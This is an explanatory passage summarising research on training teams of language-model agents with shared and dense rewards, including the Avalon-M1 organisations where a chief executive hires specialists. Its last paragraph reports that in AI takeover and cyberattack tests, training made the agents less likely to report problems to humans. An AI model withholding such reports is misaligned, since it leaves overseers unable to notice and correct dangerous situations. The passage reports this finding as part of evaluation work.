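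The researchers compared this reward with one based on the final outcome, using the same task and starting models, and then tested the teams on seven unfamiliar tasks. For all three models they trained, the message rewards gave the highest combined score. The trained agents also disclosed more of their private information and ignored team-mates' input less often. This is the best evidence here that dense reward can improve teamwork, but the method also rewarded agents for using information correctly in their private answers, so the messages may not account for the whole gain.

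### One reward for up to nine agents

Sharing a reward doesn't always make agents lazy. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained organisations in which a chief executive can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents use one 120-billion-parameter network, and training gives every word they write the same advantage, based on the organisation's total reward.

Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The division of labour also changed. The share of attempts in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%, and in software tasks, team leaders rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. Agents received no reward specifically for reviewing work or hiring team leaders, much as Liu and colleagues' footballers received none specifically for passing.

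However, the reward was less sparse than a single mark for the final answer. Zarov and colleagues favoured tasks with measurable partial progress, such as the share of software tests passed. They also stopped each attempt at a time limit, so agents working in parallel could earn more before time ran out. Organisations that hired fewer specialists than allowed received a penalty. Zarov and colleagues did not train a version with separate credit for each agent, so we can't tell whether separate credit would have worked better.

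The trained organisations scored higher than a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, but they also wrote much more text. Letting a single agent write as much recovered about four-fifths of the gain. The organisations had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching similar scores in about a third of the estimated time.

In tests involving an AI takeover and a cyberattack, the agents almost always refused to take part, but training made them less likely to report the problem to humans. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because the agents weren't rewarded for reporting, and plan to try adding a reward for it.
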